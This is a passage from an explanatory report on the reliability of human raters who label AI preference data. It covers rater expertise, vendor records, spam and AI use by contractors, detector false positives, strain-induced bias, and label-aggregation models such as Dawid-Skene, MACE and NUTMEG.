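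| Quality | Accuracy on gold items | Correlation with the expert team |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 84% | 0.56 |
| Completeness | 87% | 0.47 |
| Factual correctness | 92% | 0.37 |
| Conciseness | 95% | 0.12 |

On these four qualities, accuracy rises as the correlation with the experts falls. The in-house raters were most accurate on conciseness, where their scores were least useful for telling which answers the experts preferred. The low correlation may partly reflect how little the answers differed in conciseness. If so, the raters' 95% accuracy isn't strong evidence of skill either. A developer choosing raters should use gold items that include many bad answers.

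The result also depends on who wrote the gold answers. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, had two physicians label the data and then settled on a final set of answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the physicians' agreement with the final answers was 0.86 and 0.90, but their agreement with each other was only 0.76. If the developer had used one physician's labels as the gold answers, the other physician would have looked noticeably less accurate.

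### Who catches an AI system's mistakes?

Raters increasingly check labels that an AI system has suggested. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what makes people good at this. They showed 2,784 US crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and the worker had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some of them. Experts had already established the correct figures.

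The researchers randomly varied three things. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to see whether first impressions lasted. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others could just reject it. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

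| Factor | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| First three suggestions right or wrong | No clear effect |
| Having to supply the correct figure | Fewer suggestions rejected, little change in accuracy |
| Bonus for the most accurate workers | No clear effect |
| Favorable attitude to AI | More errors missed and lower accuracy |
| Demographics | Mixed |

Only 1,230 of the workers had taken a survey a week earlier that measured their attitudes to AI. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. Men were more accurate than women, and people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than younger people. Black workers were less accurate than Asian American workers, the comparison group. None of these traits was randomly assigned, so the study can't show that they caused the differences.

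The advantage for skeptics may also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Skeptical workers caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, rejecting them all would be right 57% of the time, and accepting them all 43%. If the AI were nearly always right, often rejecting its suggestions could make a rater less accurate.

The kind of error mattered much more than the randomized changes did. Workers caught 82% of planted typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. If five workers voted independently on an error of this last kind, the majority would catch it 18% of the time. Beck and colleagues didn't test emissions specialists, but subject knowledge seems most likely to help with these errors. Neither a bonus nor a larger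 crowd of similar workers is a good substitute for that knowledge.

### Reliable in one subject, unreliable in another

Even an accurate measure of a rater's overall skill can mislead, because skill varies by subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, added a term, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(β × [r(y) − r(y′)])

The new term, β, measures how reliable a particular rater is on a particular comparison. The rater is guessing when β is 0 and almost always picks the answer with the higher score when β is large.

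Suppose a pharmacist and a programmer both label medical and coding answers. In each pair, the better answer scores one point higher.

| Rater | Accuracy on medical pairs | Accuracy on coding pairs | Score on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 95% (β = 2.94) | 55% (β = 0.20) | 75% |
| Programmer | 60% (β = 0.41) | 90% (β = 2.20) | 75% |

A developer who records only each rater's overall score will think the two raters are interchangeable. Assigning 1,000 medical pairs and 1,000 coding pairs to them at random should yield 775 correct medical labels and 725 correct coding labels, or 1,500 in total. Sending each pair to the right specialist should yield 950 + 900 = 1,850. This reduces the expected number of wrong labels from 500 to 150 without hiring anyone new.

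Subject scores also help settle disagreements. If the pharmacist and the programmer make mistakes independently, the chance that only the pharmacist is right about a medical pair is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%, and the chance that only the programmer is right is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. So when they disagree, the pharmacist is right about 93% of the time. With only the overall scores, the developer would have no reason to favor either rater.

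The mix of gold items also affects raters' scores. If 80% of them are about coding, the pharmacist scores 63% and the programmer 84%. A developer that drops everyone below 70% would lose its best medical rater and be left with medical labels that are 60% accurate.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on two simple control tasks with four simulated teachers, each reliable on different comparisons. On a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk, the average final reward was 890 when the program asked the most reliable teacher each time and 259 when it chose teachers at random. On a pole-balancing task, the averages were 756 and 396, but the results varied widely between runs. The program was given each teacher's exact reliability on each comparison, which no developer has for real people. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) later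 proposed a method for choosing among teachers who differ in expertise and cost.

Estimating reliability separately for each subject takes many gold items. If 50 items cover ten subjects, each rater gets only five per subject, and a rater who is right 75% of the time has a 24% chance of getting all five right. The developer could use partial pooling, which moves each subject score toward the rater's overall score when there are few items.

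There is little evidence from real specialists. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less when judging cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded, and they acknowledge that their test could easily have missed a real effect. A record of specialties would have allowed a much better test, provided the credentials were genuine and the physicians who held them did the grading themselves.

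### The conventions of a profession

The β in this model also treats a rater's mistakes as random, so it can't represent an expert who is knowledgeable and consistent but has learned to favor a certain kind of answer. If that preference comes from professional training, other experts will share it.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a possible example in ratings of emotional support. Three communication experts and a group of crowdworkers judged 200 conversations in which one speaker, not always human, shared a personal problem and the other offered support. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 measures. For instance, the experts considered the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treated the speaker's trouble as something that happens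 to everyone, while one crowdworker thought it validated the speaker's emotions. Some of the crowdworkers received an hour of training, but their level of agreement remained below the experts'.

The crowdworkers were too generous by the experts' standards. But in one set of conversations, the people who had described their problems also rated how supported they felt. On six measures, the crowdworkers agreed with these ratings more than the experts did, with a median agreement of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have inflated their ratings to be polite. Alternatively, the experts may have been measuring how well a reply followed a theory of good support rather than whether it helped someone feel understood.

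AI specialists may have a bias of their own. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably view AI more favorably than most people do, and so might miss more errors when they check an AI system's work.

Gold items won't reveal a convention that raters share with the members of their profession who wrote the items. Suppose physicians habitually prefer answers that tell people to see a doctor, even for a mild cold. A physician who shares the habit will score well on gold items written by other physicians, and a pharmacist who doesn't will look inaccurate. To find out whether the advice is better, the developer would need evidence from outside the profession, such as whether patients who received it recovered sooner.

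## What can vendor and platform records reveal?

A developer who wants a pharmacist's judgment usually pays a vendor to find the pharmacist, check their degree and supervise the work. Vendors do these things differently, which can affect the labels. If two vendors label the same items, an auditor can see whether their labels differ. To find out why, the auditor needs records of how each vendor recruits, instructs, pays and checks its raters. Those records may be incomplete or false.

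Large developers also use several vendors and replace them over time. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a passage from the newspaper that lists Accenture among the firms that rate AI answers for Google, and Appen as a former one. After Meta invested $14.3 billion in the vendor Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI started phasing out its work with Scale and Google planned to cut ties, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Labels from before and after such a switch also come from different months, and probably involve different models and instructions. The comparison would be much fairer if both vendors labeled the same items for a few weeks before the switch.

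### How a vendor leaves its mark

Vendors differ first in whom they recruit and where. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 report in The Verge and New York magazine, which 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese translation as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. One worker at the vendor Mercor judged whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate in conversations with people in Malaysia and Vietnam, many of whom seemed to be practicing English. Raters familiar with the English spoken in those countries might judge tone differently from other raters, so it would be useful to record each rater's country and dialect for this task.

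Vendors may also explain the same instructions differently. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, and rate and critique several replies. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm." Two vendors could easily train their raters to different standards of warmth. The contractors choose their own tasks from a dashboard, so a rater who prefers medical questions may end up with more of them. An auditor would need to know which tasks were available to each rater and which ones the rater chose.

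Pay per task rewards speed. If a comparison pays $1, a rater who spends four minutes on it earns $15 an hour, and one who spends one minute earns $60. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a vendor can bring it back with a time limit. One retail expert in Dzieza's report saw the limit for each task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, more than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. In addition, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so it may over-represent dissatisfied workers.

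Reviewers, who check other raters' work, can change the labels too. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer one answer, and a reviewer rejects half of the other 30 labels as mistakes. The developer receives 85 labels, 82% of which favor that answer. Raters who know that reviewers penalize unusual choices may also stop making them, and the records would then contain no rejected labels.

Contracts vary and few are public, but developers and vendors probably divide the relevant records roughly as follows.

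| Source of difference | What the developer can usually see | What is likely to stay with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The qualifications it asked for | Who applied, and how anyone checked their claims |
| Country and dialect | The countries it requested | Sign-in locations and language tests |
| Instructions | Its own guidelines | Extra training and answers given in chat channels |
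| Pay | The price it pays the vendor | What raters earn, and unpaid waiting time |
| Time limits | When it received each label | The limit in force and the time the rater took |
| Reviewers and penalties | The labels that passed review | Rejected labels, edits and reasons for dismissal |

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, quoted by Chalkidis, the data work platforms are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. Under such an arrangement, a developer that wants the records in the last column would probably have to ask for them in the contract. Raters can't supply the missing records, because many know very little about the project. Mercor's managers call the developer only "the client," and Mercor's contracts forbid workers who figure out the developer's name from sharing it, even with colleagues.

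Even the instructions given to raters can be hard to reconstruct. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI kept project materials in public Google Docs, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google, and that some of the files were editable. An auditor would need a dated copy of each version to know what a rater read on a given day.

### Documented failures

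In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said vendors had dismissed people for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said it prohibits the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Neither Cox nor the companies gave the number of dismissals or affected labels.

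One document obtained by Cox tells reviewers not to use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable." Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious. That makes it harder for raters to hide AI use, but also harder for an innocent rater to contest the accusation.

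Two of these signs depend on the rater writing something. A rater who copies a chatbot's choice between two answers and waits a plausible time before clicking leaves almost nothing for a reviewer to notice. Asking for a written critique, as Project Lily does, gives reviewers more evidence about the rater, though a chatbot can write the critique too.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Deliberately picking the worst answer distorts the labels more. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer the better answer. If a tenth of all raters click at random instead, the share choosing the better answer falls to 77%, and if that tenth always picks the worse answer, it falls to 72%.

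Spam was apparently much more common in an earlier Scale AI project for Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation of the "Bulba Experts" program, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. For 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, incorrect information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager recalled that Scale's allocations team once added 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some people Scale caught returned by using a VPN, which hides a computer's location.

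Scale called Inc.'s story inaccurate and said it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since the documents describe what contributors submitted, and the public evidence doesn't show how much spam reached Google. Google could have estimated this by having separate, trusted raters check a random sample of the delivered work.

Some of Scale's memos called for removing or turning away contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This was a poor use of provenance because honest raters in those countries would lose work, while spammers could use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere.

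### Comparing the platforms

The best numbers on differences between platforms come from online surveys rather than AI rating work. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a comparison of 13 companies that supply survey participants. The comparison used a tool from Prolific, one of the largest such companies, to detect answers that a human probably hadn't written.

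| Source of responses | Number of responses | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve companies combined | About 4,800 | Under 1% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 400 | About 16% |

Sampling error alone can't explain the gap, because with 400 responses the plausible range for Mechanical Turk is roughly 12% to 20%. But Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, including the lead author, Andrew Gordon. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, noted this financial stake and said that outsiders couldn't verify the results because Prolific had not released the tool to them. The study recruited only people with high approval ratings, so the other companies' wider pools may be worse.

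The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers gave the survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots' responses were far better than the flagged ones, and better than the human participants' on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded that most of the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts. A modern chatbot would probably pass attention checks, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them.

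These results also provide little evidence about older preference data. Anthropic collected most of its 2022 comparisons on Mechanical Turk before the release of ChatGPT, and Chalkidis notes that it did so mainly from workers with the platform's "Master" qualification.

Researchers who use crowdworkers report more AI use than the 13-company survey comparison might suggest. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated text, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using a language model for open-ended questions. That study counted people, whereas the 13-company comparison counted responses, so a participant who uses a model only occasionally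 is included in the 34% but may not add to the comparison's figure.

People who were worried about the problem may have been more likely to answer the researchers' survey. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in part of it.

### Which parts of the record can be false?

When a platform pays only nurses, or only people over 60, raters who don't qualify have a reason to misstate their provenance. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online surveys, told Retraction Watch that people have incentives to take surveys even when they don't meet the criteria, and that human fraud remains a bigger problem than chatbots. According to the former manager, clients in the Scale program required certain degrees, but nobody verified them.

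Checks can catch many false claims, but each establishes something quite limited.

| Claim in the record | How it could be false | A possible check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Someone rents or borrows an account | Match an identity document to a live photo | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Location | A VPN hides it | Compare sign-in and payment details | Which dialects the rater knows |
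| Credentials | The degree is invented or someone else's | Ask the university or licensing body | Whether the degree holder did the work |
| Age or background | The rater wanted to qualify for a task | Ask again later, without naming the requirement | Whether a consistent answer is true |
| Human judgment | A chatbot made the choice | Record typing, pasting and timing | What the rater did on another device |

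A vendor's list of experts doesn't show who gave the labels, even if every degree on it is genuine. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites an Africa Uncensored investigation that found thousands of highly qualified people recruited as "AI tutors" had been left idle. A developer paying for expertise should therefore ask for the credentials of the person who gave each label, not a summary of the workforce.

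Typing records can show that a rater pasted a large block of text, but not whether it came from a chatbot, a translation tool or the rater's own notes. Slow, irregular typing doesn't prove that the rater composed the text, because a person can retype a chatbot's answer from a phone. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes an early experiment that tracked the keystrokes of 44 Mechanical Turk workers as they summarized medical abstracts, and also used a classifier to look for text from ChatGPT.

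Monitoring software can also record the wrong times. A television writer in Dzieza's report turned the timer off while reading instructions, to look faster, and kept working unpaid after reaching the limit. Suppose a careful rater spends six hours on a task but logs three and a half. An auditor studying whether rushed work is worse would count this as fast work. If many careful raters did the same, the auditor would underestimate how much rushing harms label quality.

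### How often do detectors accuse honest raters?

In a test before the 13-company comparison, Prolific's tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of 124 completed by people. With so few honest surveys, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 2.4%. The comparison suggests a lower maximum. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of responses at the twelve companies. All of those flags could be false, but even then it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the honest responses there.

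Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high when few raters cheat by using AI. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 raters, and a detector flags 90% of those who use AI and 1% of those who don't.

| Raters who use AI | Correctly accused | Wrongly accused | Share of accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |

Repeated testing increases the risk of a false accusation. If the detector's errors are independent across tasks, an honest rater who completes 50 tasks has a 39% chance of being falsely accused at least once. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since a rater whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could trigger the detector repeatedly.

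Detectors that judge only the text are less reliable, according to Velutharambath and colleagues, especially when someone has paraphrased the AI's output or the subject is unfamiliar to the detector. Only five of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI text used such tools. Most relied on writing style or unusually fast work, and nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Yet of the 44, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers, and 16% withheld payment. When the evidence is weak, it would be fairer to run the analysis with and without the suspicious labels, as Velutharambath and colleagues suggest, and to punish nobody without better proof.

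### Could stress shift many raters the same way?

A vendor's labels could be biased even if every rater were honest and every record accurate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that sustained strain shifts raters' preferences toward answers that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and delay giving advice. If they are right, raters who share working conditions could all shift in the same direction.

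Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and they can't stop crying. One answer tells the user for four paragraphs that everything they feel makes sense. Another offers sympathy and then suggests calling a friend or a pet bereavement line. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse might prefer the first answer, even though they would have chosen the second a month earlier.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the effect on the pooled labels with a mixture formula:

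p̄ = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the probability that an unstrained rater picks the validating answer, δ is the change in that probability under strain, f is the share of labels given under strain, and p̄ is the resulting probability across all labels. The value of δ can vary with the prompt, and might be large for a message about grief and close to zero for a question about train times.

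This variation could hide the effect. In the earlier example, f is 20%, δ is 15 percentage points and the labels shift by three points. If that shift occurs only on distressing prompts, and these make up 5% of the dataset, the overall average shifts by 0.15 points. An auditor should therefore examine distressing prompts separately.

Records of raters' conditions would let an auditor detect bias with far fewer labels. Without them, an auditor comparing a clean batch at 50% with a mixed batch at 53% needs about 2,200 independent labels from each for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the vendor's logs identify which labels came from strained raters, the auditor can compare those labels, at 65%, with the clean ones, at 50%, which takes about 85 labels per group. Both sample sizes would be larger in practice because real labels are not fully independent.

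The strain could arise in two ways. Raters might carry it over from other work, such as safety labelling, in which case their preferences should depend on their earlier assignments. Or the preference task itself might include disturbing material, in which case their choices should drift during a session as they see more of it. To distinguish these, an auditor needs a code for each rater, timestamps, breaks, workload and a log of everything the rater saw, including on other projects. The auditor also needs the dates of changes to the instructions or the model, because those changes could also shift the labels.

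Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions.

| Prediction | What a test requires |
|---|---|
| Raters favor unconditional validation more as their exposure to disturbing content grows | Private records for individual raters |
| Affected models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral ones | Model outputs |
| Models trained under different rating conditions differ most on trauma-related prompts | Outputs and knowledge of those conditions |
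| On distressing prompts, affected models give much more validation relative to advice | Outputs and knowledge of those conditions |
| When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean toward support | Outputs and knowledge of those conditions |

Only the first prediction concerns the raters directly. The others could come true because a developer deliberately made its chatbot warmer, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. Even the first would be hard to interpret without random assignment, because raters with more exposure may receive different prompts, and those who cope worst may quit. The hypothesis becomes less plausible if labels stay stable once the auditor accounts for topic, model version and instructions.

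The evidence that working conditions affect preference labels is indirect so far. Most reports of psychological strain come from content moderation and safety labelling rather than preference rating. Other data workers are also under pressure. Almost Social (2026) quotes a passage from Dzieza's report in which workers who didn't know how long their tasks would last traded tips on staying awake. But nobody has shown that such conditions changed a preference label.

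The proposed pilot study wouldn't show this either. It would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three versions of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, and check whether software can measure the predicted pattern reliably. GPT-4o wrote some of that model's training answers and judged newly generated comparisons, so any pattern in the pilot data could have come from GPT-4o. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have published the audit plan but no results. Testing the cause would require either a vendor's private records or an experiment comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. The experiment would need ethical review because it could retraumatize participants.

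## Can spam be told apart from honest disagreement?

Four raters mark a chatbot's joke about a religious custom as harmless, and a fifth marks it as offensive. The fifth rater may have clicked without reading, or may be the only one of the five who follows that religion. A developer who wants to remove spam has to tell these cases apart, often using only the labels, which are the same in both. Statisticians designed the standard methods for questions with one correct answer, so on other questions these methods can remove careful raters who hold a minority view.

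### Scoring raters without an answer key

A developer with no gold items can still score raters by comparing them with each other. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method in 1979, and researchers still use it as a yardstick for new ones, as in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026). The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has one correct answer. For each rater, it estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when a given answer is correct. An overcautious rater might have this one:

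| Correct answer | Rater says "harmful" | Rater says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Safe | 40% | 60% |

The method usually starts by treating the majority vote as correct. It fills in each rater's table by comparing their labels with the current guesses, uses the tables to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

The tables determine how much weight each rater's label gets. When this rater says "harmful," the odds that the item is harmful rise by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. When the same rater says "safe," the odds fall by a factor of 12. Suppose three raters with this table label an item that is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and two say "harmful" while one says "safe." The odds are 2.4 × 2.4 / 12, or about 0.47, so the item has only a 32% chance of being harmful, and Dawid-Skene would label it safe despite the majority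 vote.

Separating spam from honest disagreement works well when there is a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation with 12 raters, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered the correct label 88% of the time and majority vote 81%. Without the two bad raters, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to about three percentage points.

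MACE, a model from 2013, focuses on spam. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, explain how it works. Each rater has a competence, the probability that they answer an item in earnest, and a spam habit, which is how often they pick each label when they don't. For any label,

P(label) = competence × [1 if the label is correct, otherwise 0] + (1 − competence) × P(label under the spam habit)

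Suppose a rater has a competence of 0.7 and clicks "safe" 90% of the time when not paying attention. They call a harmful item safe 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the time, but call a safe item harmful only 3% of the time. MACE therefore gives much more weight to the rater's "harmful" labels than to their "safe" ones.

CrowdTruth rates each rater without a probability model, by multiplying a score for agreement with other individual raters by a score for agreement with the pooled answer to each item. Suppose three raters call an item safe and one calls it harmful. A fifth rater who says "safe" scores 0.95 for agreement with the pooled answer to that item, and one who says "harmful" scores 0.32. Items on which people often disagree count for less, and so do comparisons with low-scoring raters. The scores depend on each other, so the software recalculates them until they stop changing.

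### Why a dissenting minority looks incompetent

Dawid-Skene and MACE both assume that each item has a single true label, and without an answer key, that label comes mostly from the majority. Suppose 80% of a population considers a joke harmless, 20% considers it offensive, and everyone answers carefully. If a developer asks five people at random, the minority's answer wins the vote only when at least three of them belong to the minority, which happens 6% of the time. In 33% of panels, nobody belongs to the minority, so nobody labels the joke offensive.

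Larger panels are more likely to include the minority, but they don't stop it from being outvoted. With 25 raters, the minority is missing from only 0.4% of panels, but it wins the vote in fewer than 0.1%.

Honest disagreement can also lower a rater's estimated competence. Suppose a careful rater shares the majority's view on four items in five and honestly disagrees on the rest. If MACE takes the majority's answers as true, it counts this rater as right 80% of the time. In a task with two labels, with random answers split evenly between them, a rater with competence c is right c + (1 − c)/2 of the time, so this rater's estimated competence is about 0.6. A member of the majority who answers every fifth item at random without reading it gets about 0.8, which is higher than the careful rater's score.

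Dawid-Skene can even treat a rater's "offensive" label as evidence that an item is harmless. This happens when the rater uses the label more often on items the majority calls harmless than on other items. CrowdTruth penalizes disagreement a little less because it gives less weight to items that divide people, but a rater who often disagrees with the consensus still gets a low score.

Methods that look for bad labels rather than bad raters can have the same weakness. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns first, so some developers treat a label as a probable mistake if a partly trained network predicts it badly. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (Jinadu and Ding, 2023) found that in hate speech and emotion datasets, such labels were more likely to be minority opinions, though the difference was modest. In the hate speech data, 49% of the badly predicted labels matched the majority,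 compared with 55% of the well-predicted ones.

### NUTMEG: a true label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed the assumption that causes the problem. Their model is close to MACE, but each item has a separate true label for every group of raters. The developer decides what the groups are, for instance by religion or age. NUTMEG then assumes that the labels arise as follows:

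1. For each item, every group has its own true label. Before seeing any data, the model considers all labels equally likely.
2. Each time a rater labels an item, chance decides whether they answer in earnest. The probability that they do is the rater's competence.
3. A rater who answers in earnest gives the true label of their own group.
4. A rater who doesn't picks a label according to their own spam habit.

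Given the labels and each rater's group, the software fits the model by searching for the competences and spam habits that make those labels most probable. It also calculates how likely each possible label is to be the true one.

Suppose three raters from outside the religion call the joke harmless and two followers call it offensive. A method that assumes one true label must treat some of them as spammers, most likely the two followers. NUTMEG can treat all five answers as sincere and attribute the split to disagreement between the groups.

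The model separates spam from honest disagreement less reliably when a group has only one rater on an item. The process above treats the groups' true labels as independent, so the outsiders' answers provide no evidence about the followers' true label. If a lone follower has a competence of 0.9 and chooses each label equally often when spamming, the model gives a 95% probability that the follower's label is the true one for the whole group, so a careless click can look like a religious disagreement.

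Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They created 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so each rater labeled about 17 items on average. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%.

NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As more items became divisive, majority vote, Dawid-Skene and MACE recovered fewer of the minority's answers. NUTMEG stayed fairly accurate for both groups, though less so for the minority. When disagreement was rare, it also overestimated how often the groups disagreed, which would be expected if stray clicks were counted as group opinions.

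Small groups need many more labels. In a second simulation, with 10% spam and a fifth of the items divisive, five labels per item were enough to infer the answers of a minority that made up 30% of the raters with 92% accuracy. For a minority of 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough. Random assignment would still leave 21% of items with no rater from that group. NUTMEG can fill such gaps with a guess based on other items where the remaining groups gave the same answers. Assigning raters from the small group to each item would be cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

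The simulation also matched NUTMEG's assumptions unusually well, because everyone in a group held the same opinion and spammers clicked at random. Real groups are much less uniform. In the offensiveness datasets that Wang and colleagues studied, no demographic trait explained more than about 6% of the disagreement. NUTMEG will still give a low competence estimate to a careful rater who disagrees with most of their own group, just as MACE does to a rater in the minority.

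The results on real labels were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used the politeness and offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, dividing raters by gender, age, race or education. They trained language models on the labels NUTMEG produced, then measured how well the models predicted the spread of labels that other raters from each group gave to new texts. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than majority vote, MACE or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

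Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups did not disagree systematically about offensiveness. This fits Maurer and colleagues' finding that, in the same data, the apparent group effects vanished once the analysis included a term for each rater. The gain on politeness is hard to interpret because the models trained on majority vote and MACE labels made one prediction for everybody, while the NUTMEG version had a separate output for each group. A comparison with majority vote within each group would have shown whether the gain came from removing spam or just from separating the groups.

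NUTMEG doesn't strictly need demographic data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree with each other, and these groups could replace demographic ones. This avoids asking people about their religion, but it could make spam harder to detect. Raters who always click "safe" agree with each other perfectly, so they could form their own group and appear highly competent.

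### What real spammers look like

Tests on known spammers are rare because dataset developers usually delete spammers' responses. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that still had responses from raters identified as spammers. One was an early version of DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset, from before its creators removed the spammers. The other was a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences of crowdwork, which has no correct answers.

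Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater using MACE, CrowdTruth, and average agreement with other raters (Cohen's kappa). They then removed the lowest-scoring raters, a few at a time, and checked how many people each method had correctly classified as spammers or honest raters. A filter is useful only if it classifies more people correctly than removing nobody would.

| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
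|---|---|---|
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Identified spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Classified correctly if nobody is removed | 85% | 81% |
| Filters that did better | MACE and Cohen's kappa, when removing under 10% of raters | None |

Neither these scores nor the variety in raters' answers could distinguish most spammers from honest raters. The few spammers who stood out, mostly in DICES, gave nearly the same answer every time. Many filters look for the opposite because they treat spam as random noise.

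To check this explanation, Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers. All three methods were good at finding raters who clicked at random. CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa failed to find raters who always gave the most common answer. This makes sense: if the consensus is "safe" on 80% of items, someone who always clicks "safe" agrees with it 80% of the time, which may be more often than a thoughtful rater does. MACE found all such raters in DICES but did badly on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so MACE treated the spammers' answer as correct and gave them high competence scores.

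After removing about 5% of raters, every method moved the average labels further from those of the honest raters as it removed more. CrowdTruth did so fastest in DICES.

Suppose, for example, that 90 careful raters and 10 random clickers judge a joke, and 20% of the careful raters find it offensive. If five of the random clickers also choose "offensive," the total is 23%, three points too high. Now suppose a filter removes the ten people who disagree most with the consensus, and these are eight careful raters and two random clickers who all chose "offensive." Only 13 of the remaining 90 raters, or 14%, chose "offensive," which is about six points too low and nearly double the original error.

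The 5% limit comes from two small datasets, so it's a rough guide. It also leaves most of the spam in place, since 15% to 19% of these raters were spammers. Some of the raters identified as spammers may not have been spammers. The original researchers relied on manual checks, attention tests, timing and the labels. If they noticed fixed answers more easily than other kinds of spam, this could partly explain why the detectable spammers' answers looked so fixed.

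### Raters who disagree with themselves

Another approach compares each rater's answers with their own earlier ones instead of with the majority's. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels are not preferences, and sort responses into four types. Their examples come from PRISM participants who scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, on a scale up to 100.

| Response type | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
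|---|---|---|---|
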